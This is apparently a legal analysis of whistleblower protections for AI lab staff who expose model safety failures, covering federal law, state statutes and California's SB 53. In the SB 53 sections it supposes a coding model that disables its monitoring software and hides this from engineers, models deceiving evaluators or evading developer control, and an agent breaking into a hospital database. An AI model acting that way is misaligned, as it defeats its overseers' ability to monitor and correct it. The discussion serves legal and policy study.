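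The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the act when he searched a database he was entitled to use, even though he did so for a bribe. A tester who copies logs she is allowed to open at work is therefore unlikely to violate the federal law. Her legal risk would be much greater if she borrowed a colleague's password or logged in after leaving the company. California's own computer crime statute prohibits knowingly taking data without permission, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that an employee with a valid login can violate it.

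How much an employee copies also matters. Mary Cafasso, an employee of a defense contractor, copied nearly 11 gigabytes of company data for a fraud suit on the government's behalf. In 2011, the Ninth Circuit held that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. It left open whether public policy might excuse a whistleblower who took only documents she reasonably needed, but said Cafasso's copying was too indiscriminate to qualify.

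### Posting, describing or reproducing the failure

In Version A, the tester posts her logs. This gives the public the best evidence, but it also gives the lab its strongest case against her. She has almost certainly broken her confidentiality agreement, and she may have revealed trade secrets, depending on what else the logs contain. Blacking out settings and internal instructions would weaken the trade secret claim, but the remaining text would still be confidential under most agreements.

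If she instead describes the failure in her own words, she avoids the claims about copying files and probably reveals fewer trade secrets. But a confidentiality agreement protects information as well as documents, so publishing the statement "our tests found dangerous doses in one reply out of fifty" could still breach it. She would also have less proof to show readers. If the lab sued her for defamation, though, her lawyers could demand the logs as evidence, which might make the lab hesitate to sue.

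Reproducing the failure on the public product is usually the safest way to publicize it. She could open an ordinary account at home, ask the model about the medicine, and publish the whole exchange with the date and the number of attempts. Confidentiality agreements generally exclude public information, and trade secret law permits people to learn from examining a product they obtained lawfully. A plain medical question is also unlikely to break terms of service that forbid bypassing safeguards.

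An employee should not paste a question from the lab's private test set into the public model, because the lab could then say that she had used its confidential information, even though anyone can query the model. Using inside knowledge of where the model fails could cause a similar dispute, but the lab would find it hard to call a failure secret if a patient could come across it by asking an everyday question. She may not be able to reproduce some failures because they are rare or the lab has fixed them. The lab may still be free to fire her.

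## Do general whistleblower laws protect disclosures to the press or the public?

A tester who reproduces a failure on the public product may face little risk of a lawsuit, but she still needs legal protection against being fired. Many states have a general whistleblower statute that covers every industry and, unlike Section 7, protects people who act alone. These statutes rarely protect someone who goes to the press, because legislators wrote them for people who report to a manager or an official. In some states, the report must also concern a violation of law.

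### The rules in five states

California protects employees who report suspected violations of law (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). New York and Illinois also protect employees who report serious danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*; Illinois General Assembly, *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*).

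New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act (CEPA) has separate rules for reporting a practice and for objecting to it. Monmouth University's employee notice, *Conscientious Employee Protection Act*, covers reports, and the New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 1997, Chapter 98* (1997) contains the broader wording on objections. Washington State appears to have no general whistleblower statute for private-sector employees, who rely on court decisions instead.

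| State and law | What the employee may report | Belief required | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Labor Code § 1102.5 | "a violation of state or federal statute," or of a local, state or federal rule | "reasonable cause to believe" | A government or law enforcement agency; a person with authority over the employee; a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation; a public body holding an inquiry |
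| New York, Labor Law § 740 | A violation of law, or a practice that "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | "reasonably believes" | "a supervisor" or "a public body," which includes legislatures, courts, agencies and police |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act § 15 | A violation of law, or a practice that "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" | "good faith belief" | A government or law enforcement agency; a court or official proceeding; a supervisor, principal officer or board member; a supervisor at a contracting organization |
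| New Jersey, CEPA | Reports: a violation of law, fraud or crime. Objections: also a practice "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on health, safety or the environment | "reasonably believes" | Reports: a supervisor or a public body. Objections: no list |
| Washington, court decisions | Conduct that violates the letter or the policy of the law | Reasonable belief | No fixed list |

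No later change to these rules had come to light by early December 2026.

New York's statute covers some people whom other employment laws leave out, because it defines "employee" to include former employees and individual independent contractors. It could therefore protect a freelancer whom a lab hires to attack its models. But before going to a public body, an employee must usually tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. The employee can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

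Washington's courts have sometimes protected employees who were not reporting anything. In *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), an armored-truck driver broke a company rule when he left his truck to help a woman threatened by a man with a knife. The company fired him, and the state supreme court held that this violated a public policy in favor of saving life. An engineer in Seattle might compare her public warning to his rescue. But he was responding to an attack in front of him, so she would probably have to show that people were in immediate danger and that no official could act in time.

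### Dangers that break no law

California's requirement that a disclosure concern a violation is a problem for AI staff because few laws specify how safe a model must be. Employees made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, writing that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues).

The gap is narrower than it looks, though, because federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and California has a similar statute. An employee may therefore reasonably suspect a violation even when no rule mentions AI. False advertising is the obvious example, but a violation is harder to argue when the lab has promised nothing. Wilson and colleagues point out the same weakness in securities law, where employees can accuse a company of misleading investors about its safety commitments only if it made some.

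General whistleblower laws usually don't protect an employee who reports only that a company broke its own safety policy. James Hitesman, a nurse at Bridgeway, a New Jersey nursing home, was worried about infections among the residents. He went to the media and disclosed the home's records, in breach of its confidentiality policy, according to a summary from the New Jersey Courts. Bridgeway fired him, and in 2014 the state's supreme court rejected his claim because he had relied on a nurses' code of ethics and the home's own documents, neither of which set a legal standard for its care of patients. Lindabury's *New Jersey Supreme Court Raises the Bar for Health Care Whistleblowers* says the case shows the barriers facing employees who rely on such codes and policies. A researcher who complains that her lab ignored its voluntary testing policy could face the same barrier.

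Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, advised California against making whistleblower protection depend on whether a company broke its own policy, because companies would then have a reason to adopt weaker policies. They preferred to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger," as New York and Illinois do.

That phrase has limits too. The federal statute for government employees uses similar words, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Logs in which a public chatbot recommends dangerous doses should be strong evidence on all three. A researcher who thinks the lab's next model might escape human control would find it harder to show that the danger is specific, even if the harm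 would be far worse.

### Arguments for covering the press

CEPA offers the best textual argument for protecting a public warning because it forbids employers to punish an employee who "objects to" certain practices, without specifying who must receive the objection. New York's statute also protects an employee who objects to a dangerous practice, and that part of the statute doesn't list recipients.

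New Jersey's courts have interpreted protection for objections inside a company broadly. Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist at Mobil, told managers of its Japanese subsidiary that their gasoline contained too much benzene, which causes cancer. Mobil fired him. The state's supreme court ruled for him in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998, opinion by Justice Stein), even though the people at risk lived in another country. An AI safety researcher in New Jersey who tells her managers that a model endangers its users would be in a similar position.

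Protecting an objection made in a newspaper is a much larger step. An employer would argue that the list of recipients for reports would mean little if an employee could avoid it by calling her report an objection. PEER, a group that supports environmental whistleblowers in government, gave New Jersey's protections for state employees none of the 24 points available for covering disclosures to any recipient, including the media. Hitesman's case did not settle the question because he lost for another reason.

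Section 20.1 of Illinois's Whistleblower Act is less promising. It bars employers from punishing an employee for "disclosing or attempting to disclose public corruption or wrongdoing," without specifying who must receive the disclosure. But its heading is "Other retaliation," which suggests that legislators wanted to cover more kinds of punishment, not more kinds of disclosure. "Public" may also limit "wrongdoing," which would exclude misconduct at a private lab. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which took effect in 2025, employees can sue only over violations of sections 15 and 20. An employee who relied on section 20.1 alone might therefore need the state's attorney general to bring her case.

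In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of California held that none of the whistleblower statutes Charles Matthew Erhart had invoked, including section 1102.5, protects disclosures to the press. Erhart, an auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, had reported suspected wrongdoing to the SEC and the bank's main regulator, and later sued the bank for retaliation. The day after he sued, *The New York Times* published an article about his suit, and the share price of the bank's parent company fell 30%. The bank countersued, partly for breach of his confidentiality agreement. It had not proved that Erhart gave the newspaper anything confidential, but the judge ruled that if it did, he could not use those statutes as a defense.

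California's state courts do not have to follow this ruling, but they would probably agree with it because section 1102.5 does not list the press among the recipients of protected disclosures.

The same ruling suggests an indirect way to reach the public. Erhart's complaint was a public document, and the bank objected that it contained confidential information. The judge said the confidentiality agreement did not bar Erhart from including information he reasonably needed to state his claims. An AI lab employee who sues over her dismissal can therefore put some facts about a failure on the public record, where reporters can find them. But she can do this only after the lab has punished her, and she should file any trade secrets under seal.

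### Connecticut's free speech statute

Connecticut gives private employees something close to a First Amendment right against their employers. Under section 31-51q of its General Statutes, an employer that disciplines or dismisses an employee for exercising free speech rights under the federal or state constitution owes her damages. The law can cover statements to a newspaper or online posts, because the First Amendment does not require people to direct their speech to an official. The employee also does not need to show that the conduct she disclosed was illegal.

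Her speech must address a matter of public concern, which a dangerous chatbot surely is. In *Cotto v. United Technologies* (1999), the state's supreme court confirmed that the statute applies to speech in a private workplace, although the employee in that case lost. A more serious obstacle is that the statute does not protect speech that substantially interferes with the employee's job performance or her working relationship with the employer. A lab would argue that it can no longer trust a tester who publishes its logs. That argument would be weaker if she had published only her opinion of a public product.

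A tester's protection also depends on whether she was speaking as part of her job. In *Schumann v. Dianon Systems* (2012), the court held that the First Amendment part of the statute does not cover speech that is part of an employee's duties, and ruled against a doctor who had criticized his company's new diagnostic test. Three years later, in *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors*, it held that the state constitution can protect such speech if it concerns serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. A tester's internal report that a model is dangerous could meet that standard. A post she writes on her own time is probably not part of her duties.

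Few leading AI labs are in Connecticut. A remote employee who lives there might try to rely on the statute, but the lab could dispute whether Connecticut law governs her job.

### Dismissals that violate public policy

In most states, employees can also sue under the judge-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy. The rule usually doesn't specify who must receive a disclosure, so a claim based on a public disclosure is at least possible. New York's courts have refused to adopt the rule except in very narrow circumstances.

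California's supreme court applied the rule to a product safety complaint in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998). Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and told his managers that the company was shipping defective ones. He lost his job, and the court let his claim proceed because federal regulations on aircraft safety expressed a clear public policy. A tester at an AI lab does similar work but has no comparable body of regulations to rely on. California courts require the policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation, so a general appeal to public safety is not enough.

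An older New Jersey case comes closer to a typical dispute at an AI lab. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to developing a drug for infants and others that contained a large amount of saccharin, which some researchers then suspected of causing cancer. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the state's supreme court accepted that dismissing an employee can violate public policy, but ruled against her. It saw the dispute as a difference of medical opinion about a drug that the company could not test on people without the government's permission. An AI lab could likewise argue that its researchers simply disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The case would help a lab less if it had already released its model, because the public would then be exposed to the risk.

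These claims are harder to win when the employee went to the press. Judges look for public policy mainly in statutes, and if the legislature protected only reports to managers and officials, a judge may conclude that the policy covers only those reports.

### Private and government employees under federal law

The two Boeing auditors who lost under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had first complained to managers for months about how the company audited its computer systems. A reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* then approached them. One gave her an interview, the other sent her internal emails, and Boeing fired both. The act protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator, and in *Tides v. Boeing* the auditors argued that a newspaper article may have that effect. Judge Silverman replied that this reading would protect almost any disclosure to anyone.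 Because the auditors had not raised the issue, he did not decide whether a separate part of the act, on assisting with legal proceedings, might cover some disclosures to the media. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2011, as the lawyer Michael Arnold notes in *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information to the Media*.

Silverman contrasted the act with the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers "any disclosure" of certain information by federal employees and so can protect leaks to the press. In 2003, Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was removing marshals from certain long flights to cut costs. The agency later fired him, and he invoked the Whistleblower Protection Act.

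The Whistleblower Protection Act has an exception for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law," and a TSA regulation had prohibited MacLean's. The Supreme Court still ruled for him 7–2, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, because a regulation is not a "law" for this purpose. Justia's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) explains that an agency could otherwise escape the act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing.

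A government scientist who tests AI models could rely on *MacLean* if she warned a newspaper about a specific danger. She would probably lose that protection if she revealed a lab's trade secrets, because a criminal statute forbids federal employees from disclosing them. A private lab employee who gave the same warning would have no similar right.

Staff at labs with federal contracts have some protection under a separate statute, section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and of violations of law related to the contract. The statute protects reports to Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, but not reports to the press.

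Workplace-safety law has gone further. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to punish employees for making complaints or exercising rights under it. In *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982), a federal judge in Kansas held that this ban can protect an employee who takes a safety complaint to a newspaper. The judge's approach is hard to reconcile with Silverman's, but the two statutes are worded differently, and Sarbanes-Oxley explicitly lists the recipients it covers.

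However, the 1970 act protects workers, not customers. It could help a technician who tells a reporter about exposed wiring in a lab's data center, or perhaps a tester who complains that disturbing outputs are damaging her own health, but it would not help her warn patients. She would also have only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, which decides whether to sue. Most courts do not let employees bring these cases themselves.

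### If a lab lists its shares

When a lab lists its shares on a stock exchange, its employees gain protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. Staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft already have this protection because they work for listed companies or their subsidiaries. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the act can also protect employees of a listed company's private contractors, so it might cover staff at a small firm that tests models for one of these companies.

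A stock market listing would matter most when a safety failure contradicts what the lab has told investors. Suppose the lab states in an official filing that its model passed all medical safety tests, but a tester has logs showing it failed. She could report this to her supervisor, Congress or the SEC as suspected shareholder fraud, and the lab could not lawfully fire her for doing so. She would have to reasonably believe that fraud had occurred, but she would not have to prove it. If the lab had told investors about the failure, she would have much less to report under the act, even if the model was very dangerous.

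Under *Tides*, she could still lose her job for giving the same logs to a newspaper. A stock market listing might even increase her risk of being sued, because after a public warning the lab, like BofI, could point to a fall in its share price to show how badly the disclosure had hurt it.

### The tester's post and her report to the attorney general

In Version A, the tester posts her logs on social media. Section 1102.5 almost certainly does not protect the post, even if the logs prove that the lab broke the law and the attorney general reads them online. Under the reasoning in *Erhart*, she has to give the information to a permitted recipient rather than rely on one finding it later.

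She might have a claim if the lab fired her for something other than the post. Section 1102.5 also forbids employers from retaliating because they believe an employee "may disclose" information to the government. If executives saw her post and fired her to stop her from going to the attorney general next, she could argue that this was unlawful. If she had already reported a suspected violation to her manager, that report would still be protected after she posted. The lab would say it fired her only for the post, and she would have to contest that.

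In Version C, she sends the logs to the attorney general, who is a permitted recipient. She does not have to warn the lab first, though in New York she often would. Section 1102.5 applies even though finding failures is her job, because it covers disclosures made as part of an employee's duties. She can also be protected if someone else has already reported the problem, because California's supreme court held in 2023 that a disclosure can qualify even when the recipient already knows about the violation, as Laborsphere's *California Supreme Court* explains.

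Her main difficulty is that she must suspect a legal violation. If she cannot point to false advertising, she needs another law that the lab might have broken. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI systems from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional, which would be relevant if the model had posed as a doctor. In Illinois, she could rely on the danger to patients alone. In California, SB 53 protects reports of danger only in limited circumstances.

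The contract should be less of a problem. In *Erhart*, the judge refused to let the bank enforce its confidentiality agreement against Erhart's reports to regulators. She left it to a jury to decide whether he had reasonably needed the files he copied. So the tester would be safer sending the replies about medicine than copying her team's entire archive.

The lab could still fire her for revealing trade secrets. The federal immunity for confidential reports protects her only from liability. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation but has an exception for employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. She could argue that a confidential report to an official does not violate that confidentiality, but in *Who is a "Whistleblower"?*, a California regulator advised that state law does not protect private employees' disclosures that reveal a trade secret. She should therefore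 remove system settings and hidden instructions from the logs before she sends them, and let the attorney general demand that material from the lab.

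## What do the whistleblower laws written for AI companies add?

California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of lawbreaking, but an AI model can be dangerous even when no one has broken the law. SB 53 narrows that gap by protecting certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, whether or not their employer has done anything illegal. It also gives developers new legal duties, so employees have more violations to report. It does not protect anyone for going to the press. Connecticut, Illinois and New York have passed frontier AI laws too, and members of Congress have proposed overriding laws of this kind.

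### Developers and covered employees

SB 53's whistleblower provisions are sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces them in full. The provisions bind every "frontier developer," meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates.

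In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), identified only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. There are probably more frontier developers now, because labs keep using more computing power. xAI is probably large now too, since SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026 and SpaceX's revenue would count. These sections don't protect employees of smaller AI companies, however dangerous the product.

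The main protections are for a "covered employee," someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
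- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees this covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone working on information security arguably helps prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could include much of a lab's staff. A narrow reading might include only the team that handles catastrophic risks. The tester who found the dangerous doses might not qualify if she works only on medical answers.

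The definition of a covered employee depends on the person's job, not on whether an incident has happened, so a covered employee can report a danger before it has hurt anyone. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that a concern should not have to result in dramatic events before an employee can report it, but the law's text doesn't require that.

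### Catastrophic risks and violations

A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

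- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activities and from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. But the Labor Code sections refer to any "foundation model," not only those above the computing threshold, so an employee can also report a danger from one of a frontier developer's smaller models.

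The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. Luskin thinks this requires too much, because the employee would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, not just a good-faith concern. The Institute for Law & AI considers the standard friendly to whistleblowers and notes that California already used it. The institute is right that the wording helps whistleblowers, since it can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong. But the definition of the danger does make the standard harder to meet, as Luskin argues, because an employee may have good reason to think a model is dangerous without having good reason to think it could kill more than 50 people at once.

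A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53's safety and disclosure duties without showing that anyone is in danger. Other employees can do the same under section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

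An employee who complained that her lab ignored its own safety policy used to have the same problem as the New Jersey nurse who relied on his employer's documents. It is now illegal for a large developer in California to ignore its published framework. But this also gives labs a reason to promise less in their frameworks, as Bullock and Arnold warned.

In a September 2026 dispute, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Under SB 53, an OpenAI employee who reasonably believed this could report it to the state attorney general, and the company could not lawfully punish her. The law would not protect her if she posted the same complaint on social media,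 even though the Midas Project had already made it publicly.

### Who can receive a report

Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to four recipients: the Attorney General, "a federal authority," a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, the public or an outside evaluator, even in an emergency. An employee who reported a catastrophic risk to METR, the evaluator involved in OpenAI's October dismissals, would need protection from another law.

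Outside evaluators don't get protection for their own reports either. Anyone may tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, but SB 53 doesn't stop a lab from ending an evaluator's contract for doing so.

Some of the list is unclear. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that "a federal authority" includes members of Congress. Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the nation's. This matters less, because SB 53 elsewhere requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature, which suggests it means California's, and the US Attorney General would presumably be a federal authority anyway.

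A report to the state may never reach the public, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The legislature justified the exemption by finding that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for building a weapon, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a lab failed to publish a document.

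### Contracts, the internal channel and notices

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. This helps because federal trade secret immunity doesn't expressly cover breach of contract. Section 1107.1 also lacks the trade secret exception in section 1102.5, so a covered employee who sends confidential evidence of a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General is in a stronger position than one relying on the older law. But the ban covers only disclosures that the law protects, so a lab can still enforce an agreement that forbids giving internal records to a newspaper.

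Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that she could therefore properly report an honest suspicion, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under section 1107.1 when the company fires her. The institute adds that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. That might be easy if only six people worked on an evaluation.

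Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice at all times in each workplace, give new employees an equivalent notice and periodically send one to remote staff. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

### Three failures

**A model that recommends dangerous doses** would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if it could kill hundreds of patients, because they would be harmed in separate conversations, not in a single incident. Bad medical advice also isn't one of the three listed kinds of behavior. The statute covers murder but omits manslaughter, and a person who killed someone with careless advice would more likely be guilty of manslaughter. In Version C, the tester therefore still has to rely on section 1102.5 and a suspected violation of law.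 SB 53 doesn't protect the public statements in Versions A and B.

SB 53 helps most when a model deceives its developer outside a test. Suppose a model that writes code for a lab disables the software monitoring it and hides this from the engineers. This deception can be a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, provided it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The lab must report such an incident within 15 days, and any employee with reasonable cause to believe it hasn't can report the violation.

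Before the deadline, a covered employee would have a harder time, because the lab might not have violated anything yet. She could still report a catastrophic risk by explaining how a model that evades control could cause mass harm. The lab might answer that the deception happened during a test, but that defense works only if the lab designed the test to provoke deception. It shouldn't apply if the model deceived its evaluators during an ordinary coding test.

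**A large privacy leak** may not be covered by the AI whistleblower laws. Suppose a software error exposes ten million users' conversations with a chatbot. This is a single incident, but it involves no weapon, autonomous crime or escape from control, and the cost of lawsuits isn't obviously property damage. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's database on its own could be covered, but an employee would still need reason to expect more than $1 billion in damage. Older laws are more useful here. California generally requires companies to notify people when certain personal data is stolen, so section 1102.5 could protect an employee who reports that her lab is hiding such a breach.

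### Critics and defenders of SB 53

Earlier versions of the bill protected more people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the last days of the session, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several types of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

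Leaving out contractors matters because labs often hire them to attack models and evaluate their safety. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, say lawmakers also cut protections for outside evaluation organizations at the last minute. They argue that these organizations are best placed to oversee models because they don't share the lab's conflicts of interest, but that a nondisclosure agreement can stop them from telling a regulator what they found.

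Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could still argue that the law covers some contractors, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises developers to plan for that possibility because California defines "employee" broadly. Someone who works full time under a lab's direction would have a reasonable argument for coverage, but an independent evaluation company would not.

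The 50-person threshold is harder to defend. The Institute for Law & AI calls it unprecedented and points out that New York's general law can protect a report of serious harm to one person. In its findings, the legislature said it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. That goal explains why SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, but not why their employees should lose protection when a danger threatens only 40 people.

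Critics also think the penalties are too weak to deter a rich company. The institute notes that the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document. Luskin objects that the law doesn't spell out back pay or damages and still permits arbitration agreements. Lawyers who advise employers see more risk to companies. Greenberg Traurig expects covered employees to be able to seek damages, and the National Law Review notes that these employees can sue on their own behalf, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce the developers' other duties.

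SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and the committee notes that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. Luskin and the institute overlook this part of the older law in faulting SB 53 for not guaranteeing confidentiality to employees who report to the state. An employee who wants the hotline's protection is better off calling it than sending an ordinary email.

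The bill's defenders say its modesty was deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024, and the committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" by comparison. Wiener argued that SB 53 would show that safety does not stifle success. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the general approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute's analysts, though critical, also see an advantage in limiting reports of catastrophic risk to covered employees, because they are likely to be better informed.

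Ganz and Koch object more broadly that SB 53 doesn't require a lab to act on a newly discovered risk before harm occurs, so employees have to decide whether to risk their careers by reporting it. They cite a survey by AIWI in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, so the result may not represent lab employees generally. They think California could help by hiring experts and demanding more detailed risk assessments, and they report that the Attorney General's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert.

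### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no whistleblower provisions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page shows the text as amended in 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. That text has sections on transparency, reporting and violations but none on retaliation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the act lacks whistleblower protections "entirely."

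New York's employees may still be better off than California's in some respects, because New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and has no 50-person threshold. The RAISE Act also creates new duties for developers, which gives employees more violations to report under the general law.

The Illinois General Assembly passed its own law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. It defines covered employees and catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as SB 53 and keeps covered employees' reports out of public records. It also forbids retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

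California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous internal channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors that Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois added. The more important differences are that Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, and that from 2028 it requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year and publish the auditors' reports with redactions. The public could then learn about some failures without an employee leaking anything.

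Individuals can't sue under the Illinois act, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* indicates that the same bill amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, which does allow suits.

Connecticut's protections are in the General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which mostly covers other subjects. Its definition of covered employees is similar to California's, but Ogletree Deakins reads the act as forbidding frontier developers to retaliate against "any employee" who reports a danger from a catastrophic risk. On that reading, the act could protect a report by an engineer outside the safety team that SB 53 would not. Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to set up an internal reporting process. All frontier developers must also notify employees of their rights, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. A Connecticut employee who makes a statement to a newspaper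 would do better to rely on the state's free speech statute.

### Could federal law override these protections?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. As of early December 2026, no federal statute was known to have overridden its whistleblower provisions.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Federal agencies' regulations can override state law if Congress has given the agencies that power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument, which is right about presidents but too broad about agencies.

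Congress is the greater threat to these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The preemption would cover laws "related to AI development" (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects state laws to continue to differ after November's midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

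A court might not consider a ban on retaliation to be a law about AI development, but preemption could still greatly weaken employees' protection indirectly. If Congress overrode SB 53's rules on frameworks and incident reports, employees could no longer report violations of those rules and would have to show a catastrophic risk instead. Section 1102.5 would probably survive a moratorium on state AI laws because it applies to every industry, so Ganz and Koch go too far in fearing that a moratorium would remove insiders' ability to speak up.

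SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A lab doing secret work for the government might use this exception against an employee who reported that work to California.

### Use of the new channels

No employee's report under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The reports are confidential, so this is weak evidence of how many there have been. Starting January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish yearly totals, without names, for the legislature and governor.

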